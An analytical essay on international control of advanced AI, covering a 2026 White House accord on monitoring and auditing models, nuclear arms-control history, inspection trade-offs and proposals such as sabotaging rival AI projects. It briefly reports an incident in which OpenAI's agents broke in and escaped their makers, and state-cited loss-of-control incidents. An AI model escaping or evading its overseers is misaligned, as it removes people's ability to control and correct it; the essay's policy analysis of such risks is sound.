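On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and let an independent committee of its board review the results.

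The companies cited the accord as one of their reasons for bringing in evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* connects the company's programme to the accord but, as Mowshowitz notes, doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. A weak joint commitment can therefore give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it set for itself.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", as the law firm Baker Botts reports in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Existing law might allow some enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long included companies' broken public promises to consumers among them. It's uncertain whether a vague safety commitment would count. California has also sued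 OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

It is too early to say whether the signatories will comply. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for internal controls are also due, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

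Even a company that meets every deadline may learn less from its auditors than the public expects. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that AI companies and outside evaluators agree that the science is far from guaranteeing good behaviour.

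### Appeals to governments and companies

Appeals do not bind the people they address, or most of the people who sign them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause.

Later appeals asked governments to act. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called for an international agreement on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that states should never allow. They wanted it in force by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and the Shenzhen understanding covers at most one of the uses the campaigners had in mind. The central demand of the October 2025 statement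 against superintelligence was a conditional ban. The Sanders bill takes up that demand but would make the ban permanent.

In September 2026, current employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting that bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Employees' support matters more than most signatures because companies need their skills and they could report a breach. But Google's experience suggests that their influence lasts only while the company fears losing them.

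### How durable are these promises?

| Promise | Who is bound | Legal form | Who checks | Cost of reversal | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Policy statements | No outsider | Criticism from allies and the public | No reported breach |
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | United States, China | Separate accounts of a meeting | No outsider | Diplomatic embarrassment | No reported breach |
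| Human role in military AI, November 2026 | United States, China | Spoken, as reported by Bessent | Nobody | Very low, with no agreed text | Weeks old and undefined |
| EU bans on certain practices | Companies and public bodies in the EU | Statute | Regulators and courts | New EU legislation | In force |
| No AI for weapons, 2018 | Google | Company principles | Nobody outside | Anger among staff | Dropped in 2025 |
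| Pause without adequate safeguards, 2023 | Anthropic | Company policy | The company itself | Damage to reputation | Loosened in February 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Public promises and contracts | Evaluators, on negotiated terms | Bad publicity | Under way, with narrower access at OpenAI |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary accord | Auditors the companies hire | Bad publicity, possibly legal trouble | First deadline is 31 December |

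Google and Anthropic did not keep the two promises that came under the clearest commercial pressure. Altman's promise of employee-like access led to something weaker within 65 days. These are only three cases, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. Still, in each case whoever made the promise was free to reinterpret or withdraw it. Google and Anthropic both cited competition as a reason, which suggests that a single company's promise is weakest where a rival can profit from it.

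The promises about nuclear weapons have a better record, but it is short. A promise with a one in four chance of failing each year would still survive its first four years about 32 per cent of the time, so four years without a reported breach is weak evidence that a promise will last. The same promise would almost certainly not have lasted the nearly 59 years since Sato renounced possessing and producing nuclear weapons. Japan also followed his statement with resolutions and a treaty over the next decade. Nobody has yet done that for any of the AI promises, and the oldest that still stand were made in 2022.

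## What could persuade states to bind themselves on AI?

Japan and West Germany renounced nuclear weapons while the United States protected them and kept its own. The two leaders in AI, the United States and China, have no stronger ally to protect them, and each sees the other as its main rival. Their position is closer to that of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when the Americans had the bomb, the Soviets were building one, and diplomats were discussing international control of nuclear technology.

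### The failed plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US government formed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. Their report, finished in March, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because each government would still have the means to cheat. If a country seized the authority's plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and have time to respond. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

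The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June, telling delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with states first banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks, then settling the controls later.

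The American and Soviet plans each asked the other side to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors in return for a promise of later American disarmament, which *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. The veto also mattered to the Soviet Union, which usually lost votes in the United Nations and expected that, without a veto, America's friends would decide who deserved punishment.

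Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had lost any hope it had for international control. So a compromise on the veto alone would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1952.

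AI looks harder to control than the bomb did, partly because it is commercially valuable and hard to observe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, whereas a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back. But the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946. And neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI, so they could give up similar things at the same time.

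### The price of openness

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, because a state that wants to be believed can let the other side inspect it. But inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it has learned.

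Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that might respond with an arms race or war. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − i

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if armed than if punished, and i is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the reward if it is caught or if it succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapon.

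In an invented example, λ is 0.1, G is 40 and i is 1, so the right-hand side is 3. Inspections raise τ from 0.1 to 0.6. They may also reveal secrets that would help the inspecting state in a war. That state then needs a larger share of the savings to keep the peace, which leaves less to reward the other side.

| Monitoring | τ | Reward available | Left-hand side | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
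| Intelligence agencies only | 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | No |
| Inspections that reveal nothing else | 0.6 | 10 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Inspections that reveal some secrets | 0.6 | 5 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Inspections that reveal slightly more | 0.6 | 4 | 2.6 | No |

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms competitions that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany complied. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory. Iraq, in their account, obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This explanation fits the late 1990s better than 1991, when Iraq had much to hide.

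Vaynman and Volpe apply the argument to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, because checking a general-purpose model would probably reveal its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. This separation might make later agreements possible, but it would not limit how capable either kind becomes.

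Engineers reply that inspectors don't need to see the secrets, because hashes and sealed rooms let them check whether the operator's records are consistent without learning anything else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that an AI system could examine code on site and report only whether the facility complies. They admit that this is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. Neither method hides where the data centres are, which is what a rival planning an attack would most want to know. Satellites already show the largest ones, so an honest declaration would do the most damage to a state with secret military sites.

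Better inspection technology also can't make states want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. Four proposals are meant to give states a reason to want one.

### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an exchange like the NPT's, in which countries would get access to advanced chips instead of civilian nuclear technology. An international agency would check that each country regulates the training of the largest models, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers would first give every chip an identity number and record its owner, then add random audits and build security features into the chips.

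The supply of AI chips is easier to control than nuclear supplies. By Belfield's count, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many of the steps in making an AI chip are each done by only one to three companies. The offer would suit countries such as Japan and Germany, which need foreign chips and don't lead the race. But the nuclear umbrella also helped keep these countries non-nuclear, and to match it, the leaders would have to promise to defend them against attacks that use AI.

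The plan's main weakness is that the countries providing the chips remain free to race. China, whose restraint matters most to the United States, also has the strongest reason to build its own supply. Belfield concedes that the plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or training across scattered sites make large concentrations of chips less important. Both trends are under way.

Importers would also have to trust that the supplier's policy would last. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to most countries and eased the cap for data-centre operators that met security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most companies had to comply. A government that had rewritten its laws to qualify under such a scheme would have got nothing in return.

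### Leaders who fear losing control

The leaders might instead restrain each other because neither is sure it could control what it builds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a détente between the United States and China that includes arms control for AI. He wants the two countries to use their joint lead to stop the spread of models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found a 27-year-old flaw in software that protects important networks.

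Ferguson thinks China has a reason to talk now because it is behind the United States in AI. The Soviet Union refused to limit its arsenal until it had caught up, but China has to worry about what the United States might do with its lead. He fears that without talks, China may try to take control of Taiwan's trade and chip factories.

Fear of losing control of AI may not restrain a government that expects its rival to race. Suppose the government values winning the race at 1, a rival's victory at −5, a loss of control at −10 and restraint on both sides at 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 1 − 11r, where r is the chance of losing control, so the government should hold back once r passes about 9 per cent. But if the rival will race, at the same risk, and win unless the government wins first, holding back is worth −5 − 5r. Racing is then better unless loss of control is certain, provided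 that the government would win and that its joining the race does not add to the danger.

With these invented numbers, a government would gladly stop if it could be sure the other side would too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect real governments to reason like this and to tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere to be below three in a million. They also doubt that governments would pause when a model became dangerous, because armed forces want the same abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause.

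China's position behind the United States also supports the opposite conclusion to Ferguson's. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours limits because they would slow the United States while China catches up. Chinese diplomats would propose talks under either interpretation, so the proposals don't show which is right. It would be more telling if China let foreign inspectors into its own data centres while it was still behind.

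### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it controlled the system or lost control of it, so they would try to stop the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data, hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation. A country could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

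A state that holds back only because it fears sabotage has not bound itself, and it will start again if it finds a way to protect its chips. But the threat of sabotage could support an agreement, because it makes a breach riskier and gives a country a reason to admit inspectors who can confirm that a data centre only serves customers. The three authors don't want the standoff to last for decades. They recommend agreeing on what each level of attack means and building data centres far from cities, to keep the standoff from turning into war.

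The analogy with nuclear deterrence is seriously flawed. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the danger is certain, when intelligence agencies may still disagree about what the rival is building. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks mutual nuclear vulnerability may be a special case because a few warheads do so much damage. America's AI industry is large, spread over many sites and mostly private, so the government would struggle to keep it vulnerable on purpose. Small, deniable attacks are also hard to deter, so a nervous rival might attack harmless projects.

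History partly supports the critics. American officials discussed preventive attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but never carried them out. Iraq, Syria and Iran suffered such attacks, and none could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres may therefore be least believable between the United States and China. Secret computer sabotage is more plausible, but it may only delay a project.

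Rivals would have less reason for sabotage if they didn't expect the winner to use its advantage against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Unlike a renunciation, such a promise would let the United States keep building AI. The promise is hard to believe because a penalty for breaking it that looks large today might seem trivial once the country had become vastly more powerful, and because the leaders who made it might leave office or change their minds.

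Patell and Guest think that partial reassurance might be enough, because rivals aren't sure that such dominance is possible, that the United States would achieve it, or that it would abuse it. If a rival put each of these at 50 per cent, it would see a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster. Convincing it that abuse was half as likely would reduce that to about 6 per cent. Possible measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Rivals would have to be able to check those rules, which brings back the problem of openness.

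### Middle powers go first

Campaigners, including the British group ControlAI, want countries other than the United States and China to act first. These middle powers would ban the most dangerous AI at home, agree on common limits, and then press the two leading countries to join. They have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures the chips, and South Korea supplies most of their specialised memory.

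Middle powers have started successful norms before. In 1958, Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that became a basis for the NPT. But both superpowers had their own reasons to stop the spread, and the treaty let them keep their weapons. In 2017, non-nuclear states drafted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. More than seventy states have joined it, but no nuclear power has.

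The campaign against land mines had mixed results. The 1997 treaty made mines disreputable even in countries that stayed outside it, as the United States showed when it cited the defense of South Korea to justify keeping them. Yet the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided that they needed mines again.

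The strongest objection is that most of the countries with leverage depend on the United States for their defence. Washington threatened Taiwan and South Korea when they sought the bomb, and it could threaten them far more easily than they could threaten it. Withholding chip equipment from both leading states would also be expensive for the suppliers. Middle powers can probably write rules, test inspection methods and make a ban look respectable. They are unlikely to force either leading state to accept a ban it opposes, and their own restraint removes little of the danger while the leading states continue.

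### The case against restraint

Restraint would mean giving up benefits even if everyone complied. If more advanced AI would have added one percentage point to annual growth, a five-year halt would leave the world economy about 5 per cent smaller than it could have been, a loss of more than 5 trillion dollars a year. The growth figure is a guess, and the loss could be smaller if people kept finding uses for existing models during the halt. But a halt would also delay medical treatments, which would harm sick people whether or not the feared disaster was ever likely.

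A slowdown might even make conflict more likely. Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection she co-wrote, that the most dangerous time is when no country knows how close its rivals are, so a fast and open race could be safer than a long one. Miles Brundage responds in the same collection that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety, which he says is already happening. Kreps's argument would be strongest against a pause without inspections, since inspections would reduce the uncertainty.

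Dodge and Hochberg's main objection to a treaty is that China would cheat. They argue that American courts and officials would hold American companies to it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own side ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They add that a country that obeys a ban stops learning about the technology, while one that cheats keeps learning. They would instead deny China chips, software and talent, and develop American AI as quickly as possible.

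Much of this is persuasive. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even better example than Versailles, since it was larger and better hidden. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, adds that Washington tends to keep to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the process. If that is right, better detection would not be enough. The other states in a treaty would also need to decide in advance how to respond to violations.

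But the examples don't show that every agreement fails. The Allies knew about Germany's violations and chose not to act, so the problem was enforcement, not inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy 2,692 missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking that treaty, and it left in 2019, but those missiles had already been destroyed. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspectors can never verify limits on AI appears mainly in a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote. That section is about what a model can do and hardly covers counting chips. Their own policy of denying chips to China would require tracking many of the same chips.

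Enforcement would also concentrate power. A body that can inspect every large data centre and switch off chips could favour its friends, and the plans for AI tend to give the final say to the United States, China or both. The Soviet Union had the same suspicion about Baruch's proposal. The largest companies might benefit too, since rules that only they can afford to follow would protect them from competitors. Ferguson suspects a commercial motive even in Anthropic's decision to give selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix their software.

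Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would limit abuse, but it would also let any one of them protect a cheater. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan raised the same dispute about vetoes. However, an AI race also risks abuse of power, because the winner might hold more power than any inspectorate would, with no treaty to limit it.

### Disasters and public opinion

Governments might judge these drawbacks differently after a disaster. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reproduces Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that radical proposals become acceptable when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy within five months of Hiroshima. The horror prompted serious talks, but they had failed a year later.

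Other nuclear scares led to narrower agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and banned most nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, every American nuclear utility joined a body that inspects its members for safety, Ferguson notes. Each of these measures dealt with the danger people had just seen, and none required a state to give up a capability it valued.

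A disaster can also lead to restraint in the wrong place. Ferguson observes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and he thinks this is partly because politicians overreacted to a few accidents. The response to an AI disaster would depend heavily on whom people blamed. If an AI system had clearly escaped its makers, both governments would have a reason to cooperate, but if the same damage looked like a foreign attack, each would want stronger AI of its own. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a small-scale case of AI escaping its makers. Temporary pauses and a voluntary accord followed, but no legal limit on development.

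Public opinion favours more control of AI, at least in the United States. In polls that Ferguson cites, two thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76 per cent thought it needed regulation, including almost 80 per cent of Trump's voters. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth 156 billion dollars. But people who want regulation may not want a ban, and the polls don't show how many would change their vote over the issue. These opinions were already widespread in June 2026, when Trump asked companies only to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

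Political upheaval may matter more than average opinion. The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control by making rivals less certain about the future, according to New Books Network. Argentina and Brazil fit this pattern, since their civilian governments turned contacts begun under military rule into mutual inspections. The United States will elect a new president in 2028. A new leader could be readier to negotiate, but the change would also remind China how quickly a later president might abandon any agreement.
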